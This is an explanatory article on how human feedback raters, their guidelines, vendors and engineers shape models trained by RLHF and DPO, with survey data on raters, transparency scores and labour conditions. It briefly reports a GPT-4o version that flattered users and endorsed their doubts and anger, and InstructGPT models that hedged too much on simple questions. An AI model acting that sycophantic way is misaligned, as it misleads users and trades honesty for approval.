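# Who human feedback raters are and how rater guidelines channel their influence

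## How a rater's judgement reaches a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers apply it to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, after a much longer first stage in which the model learns to continue text. After only that stage, a model may respond to a question by adding more text of the same sort instead of answering it. Later training, called post-training, turns the model into an assistant. Part of it relies on raters, whom developers pay, mostly through outside companies, to compare, score, correct or write answers.

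Raters work from written guidelines on what counts as a better answer and how to settle conflicts between criteria such as helpfulness and safety. Guideline authors, who write or approve these instructions, usually work for the developer. If a finished chatbot hedges or flatters, that tendency may therefore come from the raters, the guideline authors, or someone who handled the data in between.

### From the rater's screen to the dataset

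Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example of two answers to a user who is panicking about a presentation due the next day. Answer A warmly calls the panic a normal reaction and suggests one quick practice run and some rest. Answer B bluntly tells the user to practise, sleep and stop overthinking. Neither answer is wrong, so a program cannot choose between them by checking facts.

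Most developers keep the next steps private. The chip company NVIDIA has released some of the largest recent public datasets, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company's researchers built one from about 40,000 pairs of answers. For each prompt, two different models wrote an answer. Two vendors, companies that recruit, manage and pay raters on a developer's behalf, supplied three to five raters for each pair. Each rater chose one of six grades, running from "much better" for one answer to "much better" for the other, with no grade for a tie, or used a seventh option to reject both answers. The rater then explained the choice in a sentence or two. Raters could search the web but could not consult a language model.

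A rater's choice between two answers, called a preference comparison, is a relative judgement. As Lambert points out, the winning answer only has to seem better than the alternative on the screen, so it need not be correct or even good.

NVIDIA's engineers then threw out any pair that even one rater had marked as having no valid answer. For each remaining pair, they kept the three closest grades, dropped the pair if those three were still too far apart, and otherwise rounded their average to a whole number. Suppose five raters grade the presentation pair +2, +2, +1, −1 and −2, where positive numbers favour the warm answer. The three closest grades are +2, +2 and +1, which average to 1.67 and round to 2. The label becomes "the warm answer is better", and the two raters who preferred the blunt answer have no effect on it.

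Such cleaning also raises inter-rater agreement, the rate at which different raters give the same judgement on the same item. Wang and colleagues report 0.89 on weighted Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. They credit strict recruitment, quality control, and the removal of outliers and disputed pairs. The figure therefore applies only to the labels left after cleaning and overstates how much all the raters agreed at the start.

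### From the dataset to the model

The dataset trains a reward model, a second model that takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward, as a prediction of how much raters would favour that answer. Raters supply choices, not numbers, so developers need a rule that links the two. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired contests, and *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still gives it as the common choice:

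P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

P(A beats B) is the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B for a given prompt. r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two answers, and exp is the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power in the brackets. The last expression is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, applied to the difference in reward. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. It rises to 75% if A's reward is higher by 1.1, and to about 95% if it is higher by 3. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change the probability.

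Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible under this formula. If raters favour the warmer answer three times in four across many pairs like the presentation pair, its lead settles near 1.1, the natural logarithm of 3. The formula has no term for who the rater was, so a pool in which three quarters of raters always prefer warmth and one quarter always prefer bluntness produces the same reward as a pool of identical raters who each choose warmth three times in four. The strength of a preference can also be lost. Lambert notes that in Anthropic's early work, raters used an eight-point scale, but the reward model received only a win or a loss.

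Reinforcement learning comes next. The language model writes new answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. No rater reads these answers, but whatever the reward model learned from raters about panicking speakers now improves or worsens the language model's answers to prompts that no rater saw.

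Left unchecked, this process would push the language model towards odd answers that happen to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the model departs from its original version, the one that entered reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the exact solution to this problem. The best attainable model takes each answer's original probability, multiplies it by exp(r/β), and divides by a constant that makes all the probabilities add up to one. In a comparison of two answers to the same prompt the constant cancels:

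π(A) / π(B) = (π₀(A) / π₀(B)) × exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

Here π(A) is the probability that the trained model writes answer A in response to the prompt, and π₀(A) is the same probability for the original model. π(B) and π₀(B) are the corresponding probabilities for answer B. The positive number β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty. The larger it is, the closer the trained model stays to the original and the less the reward changes it. Training multiplies the odds of A over B by exp(reward difference / β).

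β has a large effect on the trained model even when the raters' judgements stay the same. Suppose the original model was four times as likely to write the blunt answer as the warm one, and that the warm answer leads by 1.1, which corresponds to three in four raters preferring it. With β at 1, training multiplies the odds of the warm answer over the blunt one by 3, and the blunt answer remains slightly more likely. With β at 0.5, the factor is 9, and the warm answer becomes more than twice as likely as the blunt one. With β at 0.1, the factor is 3 to the tenth power, or 59,049, and the blunt answer becomes very unlikely compared with the warm one. Real training only approximates the exact solution, but the direction holds: whenever β is below 1, training multiplies the odds of the majority's preferred answer by more than the ratio of raters who prefer it to those who don't.

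Rafailov and colleagues also showed that developers can skip the separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), rearranges the same equations to train the language model directly on raters' comparisons. The raters' choices and the penalty serve the same purposes as before.

### Kinds of rating work

Comparing answers is one job among several, and the others enter the chain at different points.

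| Work | What the rater produces | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Written demonstration | An exemplary answer to a prompt | Trains the model directly, by imitation |
| Preference comparison | A choice between answers | Trains the reward model, which steers the training of the language model; under DPO, trains the language model itself |
| Safety label | A mark for violent content, harmful advice and the like | Trains a filter, contributes to the reward, or counts failures in an evaluation |
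| Adversarial testing | Prompts meant to provoke bad answers | Serves evaluation; becomes training data once someone labels or corrects the answers |
| Rubric writing | A list of criteria for grading answers to a prompt | Guides a grader, whose score serves as a reward or as a test result |

One workforce may do several of these jobs. Workers on outside platforms do preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing for Anthropic, according to its documentation for the model Claude Opus 4.8, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that records companies' policy clauses. *Locating Risk* (2025), a study of people who annotate data, moderate content and test AI for safety, describes workers ranging from in-house staff to crowdworkers on online platforms.

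A filter is a separate program that reads prompts or answers and blocks dangerous ones. Labels used to train the filter do not change the language model, and a developer can switch the filter off without retraining anything. Safety labels used only to evaluate a finished model affect its behaviour only if someone acts on the score, by delaying a release or ordering more training.

Rubrics break one broad judgement into many narrow ones. In an example from Lambert, a user asks for five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. Five of the rubric's criteria are hard rules, such as naming exactly five artefacts from different cultures and periods, and five are looser principles, such as clarity. People can write rubrics, but in the training methods Lambert describes, a language model often writes the rubric and a language model applies it.

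### Human ratings beside AI feedback and automatic checks

Post-training now uses two other sources of reward alongside human ratings. One is AI feedback, in which a model applies written principles to make the judgements that raters would otherwise make. The other is an automatic check, such as a program that confirms the answer to a mathematics problem or runs code against tests. Automatic checks suit tasks with a right answer, but Wang and colleagues argue that human preference still matters for tasks such as writing an engaging story, because pace and creativity can't be checked this way.

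In the September 2026 edition of the textbook, Lambert estimates that one human preference judgement costs about $1 or more, sometimes above $10 per prompt, while one from a strong AI model costs less than a cent. AI-written answers have largely replaced human demonstrations, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. Academic studies find that AI preference judgements perform about as well as human ones, yet the leading developers still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is noisy but has little systematic bias, while AI data is consistent but has biases that spread through the whole dataset. In evaluation, AI models do much of the scoring, but people still create the tests and reference answers.

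Lambert states that the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. Anthropic (2026) says that post-training for its Claude 5.5 models aims at behaviour in line with the values in its published constitution. It lists synthetic data and user feedback among the sources but does not give a share for paid ratings.

The workforce is nonetheless large. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), about 50,000 people generated some 133 million exchanges on Anthropic's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. These were exchanges with models, not preference comparisons, so the figures are better evidence of how many people Anthropic engages than of how much their judgements affect training. They do show that AI feedback has not made human raters obsolete.

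### Who can change a label

At least six people or groups can alter what a model learns from the presentation pair. The guideline author may have written that distressed users need warmth, or may have left the point open. Guideline authors can also keep ruling on cases after rating begins. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues wrote the instructions and then answered raters' questions about edge cases in a shared chat room (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

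The vendor trains and manages the raters, and may shape their habits. In NVIDIA's data, raters from the vendor Scale AI mostly gave firm verdicts, while raters from Translated, the vendor for languages other than English, more often chose "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI may have trained its raters, explicitly or not, to judge more strongly. They also suggest that the multilingual prompts may have been easier and the answers closer in quality. Their data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

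A recruiter first decides who becomes a rater. The NVIDIA project required a relevant degree for science questions, software work experience for code, and fluency for tasks in other languages. The rater then makes the choice, using personal judgement where the guidelines are vague, conflict or don't cover the case. A reviewer may reject the work or dismiss a rater. Finally, an engineer decides which labels to drop, how much weight to give the rest relative to other rewards, and how strong to make the penalty β.

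A preference comparison always records the rater's judgement, but someone else's decision may have determined the result. A person's decision made a difference if changing it, with everything else held fixed, would have changed the trained model. Suppose the guidelines require warmth towards distressed users, and a rater who prefers blunt advice follows them and picks the warm answer. The dataset records that rater's choice, but any other rater who followed the guidelines would have made the same one, and only a change in the guidelines would have reversed it. If the guidelines leave the point open, the rater's own taste decides the label. If an engineer discards the label, neither the guidelines nor the rater's taste affects the model through it.

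In practice, it is harder to separate the raters' influence from that of their guidelines. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that their models hedged too much on simple questions, and suspected that this was partly because they had told raters to reward humility about what one knows. If they were right, the raters recorded a preference that the researchers had asked for.

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger, then withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the fault to a combination of changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, which the company believes weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check. Users cast the votes, but OpenAI chose to add them to the reward and set their weight.

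The same question is mostly open for paid raters. Lambert's list of the field's unsolved problems includes whether professional raters, when told to follow a set of preferences, "follow the instructions or their innate values". Outsiders can seldom check, because developers rarely publish both the guidelines they gave raters and the data the raters produced.

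## What developers have disclosed about their raters

The fullest public descriptions of raters date from 2022, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each surveyed people who had worked on an early conversational or instruction-following model and published the results in a research paper. The pools were small, from about 30 people to just over 300, and the models are long out of use. Developers have published much less about the raters behind later models.

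### OpenAI's InstructGPT raters

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through the vendor Scale AI and through Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. Ouyang and colleagues chose them with a screening test. Candidates flagged texts that might provoke strong negative feelings and ranked several model answers to the same prompt, and the researchers compared these flags and rankings with their own. Candidates also wrote answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7. The researchers picked people somewhat subjectively, with soft cut-offs of 75% agreement on flags and rankings and a grade of 6 for the written answers.

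OpenAI wanted a team that could recognise offensive speech about many different groups, but it could not legally hire by demographic criteria. Instead, it asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge.

The test let the researchers influence the data before any rating began. Candidates whose rankings often differed from the researchers' were less likely to be hired, so the pool leaned towards people who already judged answers as the researchers did. Some of the preferences that appear to be the raters' may therefore be the researchers' own, introduced through hiring rather than through the guidelines.

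OpenAI later sent the raters a voluntary, anonymous survey, and 19 replied, a little under half the pool. The published nationality percentages are consistent with 18 answers: four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans, and one person each from Albania, Brazil, Canada, Colombia, India, Uruguay and Zimbabwe. Fourteen of the 19 were under 35. Seventeen had a university degree, and seven of those had a master's. There were nearly equal numbers of men and women.

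Ouyang and colleagues describe the raters as mostly English-speaking people living in the United States or Southeast Asia. The survey supports this only loosely. Filipinos and Americans make up seven of the 18 respondents, so "mostly" holds only if the Bangladeshis count as Southeast Asian, though Bangladesh is in South Asia. The survey also asked for nationality, which may differ from where a person lives.

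The missing replies matter more than the wording. If the pool had exactly 40 people, 22 of them gave no nationality, so the American share could be anywhere from 3 in 40 (about 8%) to 25 in 40 (about 63%). The survey doesn't rule out either extreme.

People who answer a voluntary survey may also differ from those who don't. The same 19 raters all said they were glad to have done the job and found the instructions clear, and none disagreed that the pay was fair. The whole pool may have been content, or discontented raters may have ignored the survey.

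The screened raters agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. OpenAI also hired a second group from the same vendors without giving them the screening test, and kept their judgements out of the training data. This group agreed slightly more often, on 77.3% of comparisons. Screening raters for agreement with researchers therefore did not visibly increase their agreement with one another, although the two groups may have rated answers of different difficulty.

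Ouyang and colleagues used the held-out raters to check whether InstructGPT had merely learned the tastes of its training raters. The held-out raters preferred its answers to those of GPT-3, the model it started from, at about the same rate as the training raters did. In a related test, the researchers divided the training raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and measured how well the models predicted the choices of the fifth. The models predicted 69.6% of choices in the unseen group, against 72.4% in the groups they had trained on, so swapping one set of raters for another within this pool made little difference.

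That result could mean that the groups shared the same tastes or that they followed the same guidelines, and the test cannot separate these explanations. Averages can also hide a minority that consistently disagrees. Ouyang and colleagues point out that they had only one contractor label most comparisons to save money, so most of the dataset does not show where a second rater would have disagreed.

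OpenAI's InstructGPT paper names several groups that the model is aligned to. The raters wrote the demonstrations and made the comparisons, and the researchers wrote the guidelines. OpenAI's customers supplied about 80% of the training prompts for the comparisons. These customers came from a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees, which tilted the group towards the company's own networks. Raters wrote about 89% of the prompts for the demonstrations, although the researchers built some of these from shared templates.

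Ouyang and colleagues add that the raters' preferences depended on their instructions, on being paid, and on who paid them. They do not argue that raters, researchers or customers were the right people to align a model to, and they call for more study of how different instructions change the data.

### Anthropic's crowdworkers

Anthropic described its early raters in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which draws on roughly 160,000 comparisons. The company recruited US workers with the "Masters" qualification on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for a fixed fee each. It hired others through Upwork and paid them by the hour. The researchers had also tried Mechanical Turk's general and international workforce but thought the quality of the work was considerably lower. They based this judgment, which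 helped decide that the raters would be American, on spot checks and not on a systematic study.

Each worker chatted with a model about a subject they chose. At every turn the model gave two answers, and the worker picked the more helpful and honest one. In an adversarial version of the task, the worker tried to provoke harmful answers and picked the more harmful one. The same people therefore chose the subjects and judged the answers.

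Early in the project, about 20 workers had produced roughly 80% of the data. The researchers read their conversations and kept those who wrote with the most sophistication and variety. This became a "select" group of around 30, about half from each platform, who received the high-priority tasks and talked with the researchers daily on Slack. Other Mechanical Turk workers mainly received adversarial tasks, on a less regular schedule.

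Anthropic gave its workers lighter instructions than OpenAI did and mostly let them rely on their own sense of what was helpful or harmful. It did not screen workers for agreement with its researchers. When the researchers measured agreement afterwards, it averaged about 63%, which they called poor. Random guessing between two answers would give about 50%, and OpenAI had set its cut-off at 75%.

Low agreement leaves more room for the raters' own views, but it doesn't directly measure them. Some of the disagreement came from error, as workers often preferred answers with web addresses that did not work. Difficult topics also contributed, since workers who chose them tended to agree less with the colleagues who reviewed their conversations.

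In an anonymous survey, Anthropic received replies from 115 general workers and 28 select workers. Those 28 must be nearly all of the select group.

| | General workers (115 replies) | Select workers (28 replies) |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 52% | 46% |
| Aged 25 to 44 | 59% | 82% |
| White | 82% | 68% |
| College degree or higher | 64% | 71% |

General workers mainly did adversarial tasks, so the right-hand column is the better guide to who judged helpfulness, and it includes no one over 54.

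Another Anthropic paper, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), covers the adversarial work in more detail. Its pool was 324 workers in the United States, 307 from Mechanical Turk and 17 from Upwork. They made 38,961 attempts to get a model to misbehave. In conversations with one of the models, they also chose the more harmful answer, and the researchers used these choices to train a reward model for harmlessness. The researchers deliberately did not define "harmful", so what the reward model learned about harm from these comparisons came from the workers' own judgement.

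The red-teaming paper includes a demographic table for 115 of the 324 workers, a response rate of about 35%. The counts are identical to those for the general workers above, so the two papers report the same survey of this group. The red-teaming paper's text gives slightly different percentages from its table, 79% white and 66% with at least a college degree. Those percentages match the combined totals for general and select workers (113 and 94 of 143 people, respectively).

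On either count, these raters were about twice as likely to have a college degree as the US population, for which the researchers cite a census figure of 32.9%. The researchers describe white people as slightly over-represented compared with a census figure of 75.8%. That comparison hides a larger gap, since only one of the 115 respondents identified as Hispanic, Latino or Spanish, compared with nearly a fifth of US residents.

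Raters who lived in the same country still disagreed about harm. Anthropic had three reviewers read each of 1,000 conversations and judge how far the attacker had succeeded in making the assistant say something bad. Agreement among the attacker and reviewers, measured by Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for chance as Cohen's does, was 0.32 on a five-point scale and 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure. Agreement among the reviewers alone was 0.55 at best. The researchers could not check whether older and younger workers, or men and women, judged harm differently, because the anonymous survey replies were not linked to the work.

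### Google's volunteers and crowdworkers

*LaMDA* (2022), Google's paper on its dialogue model of the same name, reports that 86% of the volunteers who talked with the model answered an optional survey. This response rate was higher than those of OpenAI's survey and Anthropic's survey of adversarial workers. The paper counts 106 volunteers, but anyone who joined several sessions is counted several times because Google had removed identifying details to protect privacy. Another 20 people, who were paid crowdworkers, did the same task, but their survey had no option for nonbinary gender or for more than one ethnicity.

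A separate group of 116 people from a US crowdworker pool labelled answers for safety. Google's researchers acknowledge that their raters may not reflect the model's users and that people aged 25 to 34 were overrepresented.

*STAR* (2024), a later Google DeepMind study of adversarial testing, includes tables of its participants' ethnicity, gender, age, disability and religion. All of them lived in the United States, for what the researchers call logistical reasons. About 55% were white, 24% Black and 13% Hispanic, with some people in more than one category. The study also reports that they worked 3,236 hours, split almost evenly between attacking models and labelling the results. The participants helped develop a testing method, so the tables do not describe the people who supplied preference comparisons for Google's chatbots.

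### Headcount and share of labels

Each rater counts once in the demographic tables, but a reward model learns from comparisons, so a rater who makes 2,000 comparisons has twenty times the weight of one who makes 100.

Upwork and Mechanical Turk each supplied about half of the workers in Anthropic's select group, but the Mechanical Turk workers made 80 to 85% of the group's comparisons in a typical week. They chose to take on more work, and they were paid per task, which rewarded speed.

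Suppose the group had exactly 30 members, 15 from each platform, and all of them judged many pairs of answers like the warm and blunt ones to the user panicking about a presentation. The preferences below are invented, but the split of work uses the lower of Anthropic's two figures.

| | Workers | Workers who prefer warmth | Share of comparisons | Comparisons won by the warm answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
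| Mechanical Turk | 15 | 3 (20%) | 80% | 16% of the total |
| Upwork | 15 | 12 (80%) | 20% | 16% of the total |
| Whole group | 30 | 15 (50%) | 100% | 32% of the total |

These workers would split evenly in a survey, but the blunt answer would win 68% of the comparisons used to train the reward model. The model would therefore give the blunt answer a reward about 0.75 higher than the warm one's, the natural logarithm of 68/32. With the penalty β at 0.5, training would then multiply the odds of a blunt answer over a warm one by about 4.5. If every worker had made the same number of comparisons, the two rewards would have been equal and training would not have changed the odds.

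In this example, a payment scheme determined which half of the group the model would follow, even though no one changed their mind and the guidelines stayed the same.

The adversarial data was even more lopsided. About 50 workers made roughly 80% of the attacks, on average more than twenty times as many each as the other workers. The survey reached 115 of the 324 workers, but it is unknown how many of the 50 were among them. The demographic table could therefore describe people who made anywhere from at most a fifth of the attacks, if none of the 50 were surveyed, to at least four fifths, if all of them were.

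A developer could avoid this problem by publishing each demographic group's share of the comparisons, but it would have to link survey replies to work records, if only through a code number. Anthropic collected no identifying information with its survey, which protected its workers but ruled out such a link. In a group of 28, a few answers about age and ethnicity might be enough to identify someone.

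Even a perfect table from 2022 would be a poor guide to current raters. Anthropic's researchers noted that their pool was already changing during that project. The Next Web put the number of people on the company's feedback platforms in the year to April 2026 at about 50,000, more than 150 times the size of the 2022 adversarial pool. The work has also changed. NVIDIA's recent project set professional requirements for science and code, which Anthropic's early project did not.

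### Disclosure about recent models

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison for recent models. It scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what each had made public about its flagship model as of May 2025. The models included OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4, Google's Gemini 2.5, Meta's Llama 4, xAI's Grok 3, Alibaba's Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1, all of which now have successors.

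Three of the 12 indicators on how companies acquire data relate to raters. A company earns a point for naming its five largest sources of new human-made data, another for publishing the instructions it gave each source, and a third for explaining how the workers were paid, where they were and what labour protections they had. Wan and colleagues report each company's score on all 12 indicators as a percentage, which converts into points as follows.

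| Points out of 12 | Companies |
|---|---|
| 12 | IBM |
| 11 | AI21 Labs |
| 7 | Writer |
| 4 | Google, Meta |
| 3 | Anthropic |
| 2 | Alibaba, Amazon, DeepSeek |
| 1 | OpenAI |
| 0 | Midjourney, Mistral, xAI |

Three of the indicators concern human data, so any company with fewer than three points must have missed at least one of them. Seven of the 13 companies did, including OpenAI, xAI and both Chinese developers. Anthropic, with three points, could have met all three only if it missed the other nine indicators, which cover matters such as web crawling and the use of customers' data.

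The *OpenAI Transparency Report*, from Stanford CRFM, the research centre that runs the index, gives OpenAI zero for both instructions and labour practices, and records the instructions as "Not disclosed". In 2022 OpenAI had published long excerpts from its guidelines and a table of its raters' nationalities.

A company that leaves its raters to a vendor could in principle score well on the index without disclosing anything about them. Wan and colleagues give credit to a developer that lacks the information if it names the party it depends on for it, and they generally give credit when a contract forbids disclosure and the developer says so. The indicator on workers covers their location but not their age, education or nationality, so even IBM could have earned its full marks without publishing a description like the ones from 2022.

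Earlier editions examined data labour in more detail. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) used seven indicators for it, covering wages, protections, employers and the countries where people worked. About half a year later, *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, 2024) still listed data labour among the subjects on which most or all developers were opaque. Several companies disclosed new information about it that year by stating that they used no human labour to create training data.

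In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the average score across all 100 indicators fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Some of that drop may reflect changes to the index, because Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the indicators and made others stricter. The fall in participation is stronger evidence that companies became more secretive. In 2025, 30% of the companies the team contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. For those that did not, including Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, the team searched public documents. It may have missed some, although each company had a chance to correct its scores.

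Some companies also published fewer of the documents that might describe their raters. Stanford University (2025) noted that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4 and that Google released its Gemini 2.5 report late.

Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.8 lists the kinds of work that people on outside platforms do, but it gives much less information about who the workers are than the company's 2022 tables did.

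Leading developers regard their preference data as an advantage over rivals, which gives them a reason to stay silent. Competition can't be the whole explanation, though, because IBM also sells models and earned every point for data acquisition. Wan and colleagues conclude from the spread of scores that how much a company discloses about building its models is largely its own choice.

### What the law requires

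The European Union has narrowed that choice slightly. Its AI Act requires developers that offer general-purpose models there to publish a summary of their training data, using a template from the EU's AI Office. This requirement took effect on 2 August 2025, with penalties for noncompliance from 2 August 2026. Wan and colleagues explain that it applies whether or not a company has signed the Code of Practice, which sets out one way to comply with the Act.

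They expect the summaries to make training data more transparent, but observe that the Act requires little public disclosure from developers overall. The duty concerns data, so a company can summarise preference comparisons without describing the people who made them. The Code also encourages signatories to consider publishing some or all of the information they document, but does not require it.

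## What reporting, company records and workers show about the vendors

Developers have published little about their current raters, so most public knowledge of them comes from journalists, unions, financial documents and raters who agreed to talk. Much of it concerns vendors, which usually sign raters' contracts and pay their wages. A vendor may also decide where to recruit, whom to turn away, how fast people must work and whose labels to reject. Each of these decisions can change the data without the developer's knowledge.

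### From contract to dismissal

The work starts with a contract that sets out what the developer wants and what it will pay. Late in 2021 OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama, a San Francisco company that employed people in Kenya, Uganda and India. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), an article in TIME magazine, describes the project using hundreds of pages of internal documents and interviews with four Sama employees. About three dozen workers in Kenya labelled passages that described sexual abuse, hate speech or violence, and OpenAI used the labels to build a filter that detects toxic text. These workers were not choosing between chatbot answers, but few other projects document so fully how a vendor operates.

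OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour for the work. It told Perrigo that it set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. The price still limited whom Sama could hire, because a vendor cannot employ Americans who expect $15 an hour at that rate. A developer can therefore influence where its raters live through the price it pays, even if it doesn't specify a country.

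Google uses raters from GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of the Japanese conglomerate Hitachi, and GlobalLogic gets some of them from staffing agencies. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Alphabet workers' union AWU-CWA and the non-profit TechEquity, reports at least seven such agencies. There may therefore be two companies between a rater and the Google engineers who use the ratings.

Vendors find many raters through recruiters and job advertisements. Ricardo Levario had quit teaching elementary school with no other job lined up when a recruiter looking for teachers contacted him on LinkedIn. In May 2023 he became one of GlobalLogic's first 25 "super raters", as Fraizer reported in *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (2025). 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) describes a former journalist with the pseudonym Katya. AI had taken over much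 of the available work in her second career, content marketing. She followed an advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour or more to the website of Mercor, a vendor that supplies professionals to AI developers.

Recruiting in this way selects for people who need work at that moment and can do it from home, before anyone looks at how they rate. In AWU-CWA and TechEquity's survey of American data workers, 34% of respondents reported a disability. Interviewees said the jobs suit people who can't work in conventional workplaces because of ill health or caring duties.

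Mercor then screened Katya through an interview about her CV with an AI named Melvin. The offer that followed required a contract, a background check and monitoring software on her computer. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's own researchers tested candidates and knew whom they were rejecting. When a vendor does the screening, a developer that receives only finished labels can't see who failed, so it can't tell whether the test removed careless people or people with unusual tastes.

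Training can be brief. In its second offer to Katya, Mercor asked her to join a Zoom induction on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after signing the contract. In the union survey, 87% of respondents said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. Raters without adequate training have to rely on their own sense of a good answer or guess what a reviewer wants.

Nobody told Katya whose model her first project would train or what the project was for, and managers called the developer only "the client". In her second project, she scored real conversations on how well a chatbot followed instructions and whether its tone was appropriate. Many of the users seemed to be people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising English. Her scores reflected her own idea of a suitable tone and didn't include the users' views.

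Developers may know just as little about the raters. OpenAI said it had understood that Sama's workers could refuse any task without penalty and that Sama limited their exposure to explicit material. All four employees Perrigo interviewed said the work had scarred them mentally and that counselling was rare and unhelpful. Sama replied that its workers could see licensed therapists at any time, individually or in groups.

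Raters and developers sometimes communicate. In March 2022 a Sama worker asked OpenAI's researchers whether to label an explicit story as sexual violence, because it began with a rape but later made the victim's consent ambiguous. The document recording her question contains no reply, and OpenAI declined to comment. If OpenAI didn't answer, someone at Sama had to decide what OpenAI meant by sexual violence.

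A vendor also controls who gets which tasks, and when. Sama divided its three dozen workers into three teams, one for each kind of harm, so only about a dozen people labeled each kind. Katya's first project at Mercor had several hundred people on it, but work stopped two days after she started, and a supervisor cancelled the project a few days later. Two thirds of the respondents to the union survey spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for that time. Workers who can't afford to wait will do less of the rating or leave.

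Sama employed quality analysts to check the labels of junior staff, and other workers reviewed what Katya wrote. According to Fraizer, GlobalLogic expected people who moderate content for Google's AI to maintain 97% accuracy and forbade them to ask one another too many questions. Measuring accuracy requires an answer key, so whoever writes the key decides what counts as accurate.

A target like this could force raters to record preferences they do not hold. Suppose a vendor applied it to comparisons, and 5 in every 100 were pairs like the warm and blunt answers to the user panicking about a presentation. If the answer key always marks the warm answer as better, a rater who always prefers the blunt one but matches the key on everything else scores 95%. To reach 97%, the rater must choose the warm answer in at least two of the five pairs.

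Now suppose the vendor dismisses the quarter of its raters who prefer bluntness. Their choices would have kept the warm answer's lead in reward to about 1.1. Without them, all the new comparisons favour warmth. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a larger lead always fits unanimous choices slightly better, so the lead keeps growing until some other limit on training stops it. The developer would see raters in perfect agreement and could not tell from the labels that a quarter of the original pool had disagreed.

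Speed also affects how much thought workers give each label. Three Sama employees said managers expected them to read and label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama put the figure at 70. That is two to four minutes per passage by the employees' figures and nearly eight by Sama's. Some passages ran to well over 1,000 words, which would take most people about four minutes just to read. Workers earned commission for both accuracy and speed. In a survey of workers in the United States, more than half of those who had an estimated time for each task said it was often too short to do the task accurately.

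### Where raters live and what they earn

Sama's workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, depending on seniority and performance, according to Perrigo's documents and interviews. At the time, the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52. Sama said its workers could earn between $1.46 and $3.74 after tax, but would not say which jobs paid the most. It added that the $12.50 OpenAI paid also covered infrastructure, benefits, quality analysts and team leaders.

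Workers took home between 11% and 16% of what OpenAI paid per hour by Perrigo's figures, or between 12% and 30% by Sama's. Business Today Kenya reported that Naftali Wambalo, a Sama worker with a mathematics degree, told the American programme 60 Minutes that the pay was under $2 an hour before tax.

The labels these workers produced for a toxicity filter would not have shaped ChatGPT's vocabulary. But the workers are sometimes confused with the raters who taught ChatGPT how to write, for instance in the claim that African raters explain its frequent use of the word "delve".

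*Behind the AI boom, an army of workers in 'digital sweatshops'* (Tan and Cabato, 2023) describes thousands of young people in Cagayan de Oro, in the Philippines, who labelled data on Remotasks, a platform owned by the vendor Scale AI. They worked in internet cafes, crowded offices or their homes. The two Washington Post reporters found that the platform sometimes delayed or withheld payment without explanation. They interviewed 36 current and former Scale AI freelancers, according to the Columbia Journalism Review, which also noted that pay often fell below the minimum wage.

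Remotasks once paid as much as $200 a week. Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Scale AI creating race to the bottom*, which excerpts the Post's investigation, dates a steep fall in pay to 2021, around the time the platform expanded to India and Venezuela. Filipino freelancers who had earned $10 a task on some projects came to earn less than one cent. The tasks may have become smaller, so hourly pay could have fallen less sharply than pay per task. If a vendor moves work to whichever country accepts the lowest rate, whose judgements enter the data depends on the vendor's costs. Philippine officials said they were unsure how to regulate the platform.

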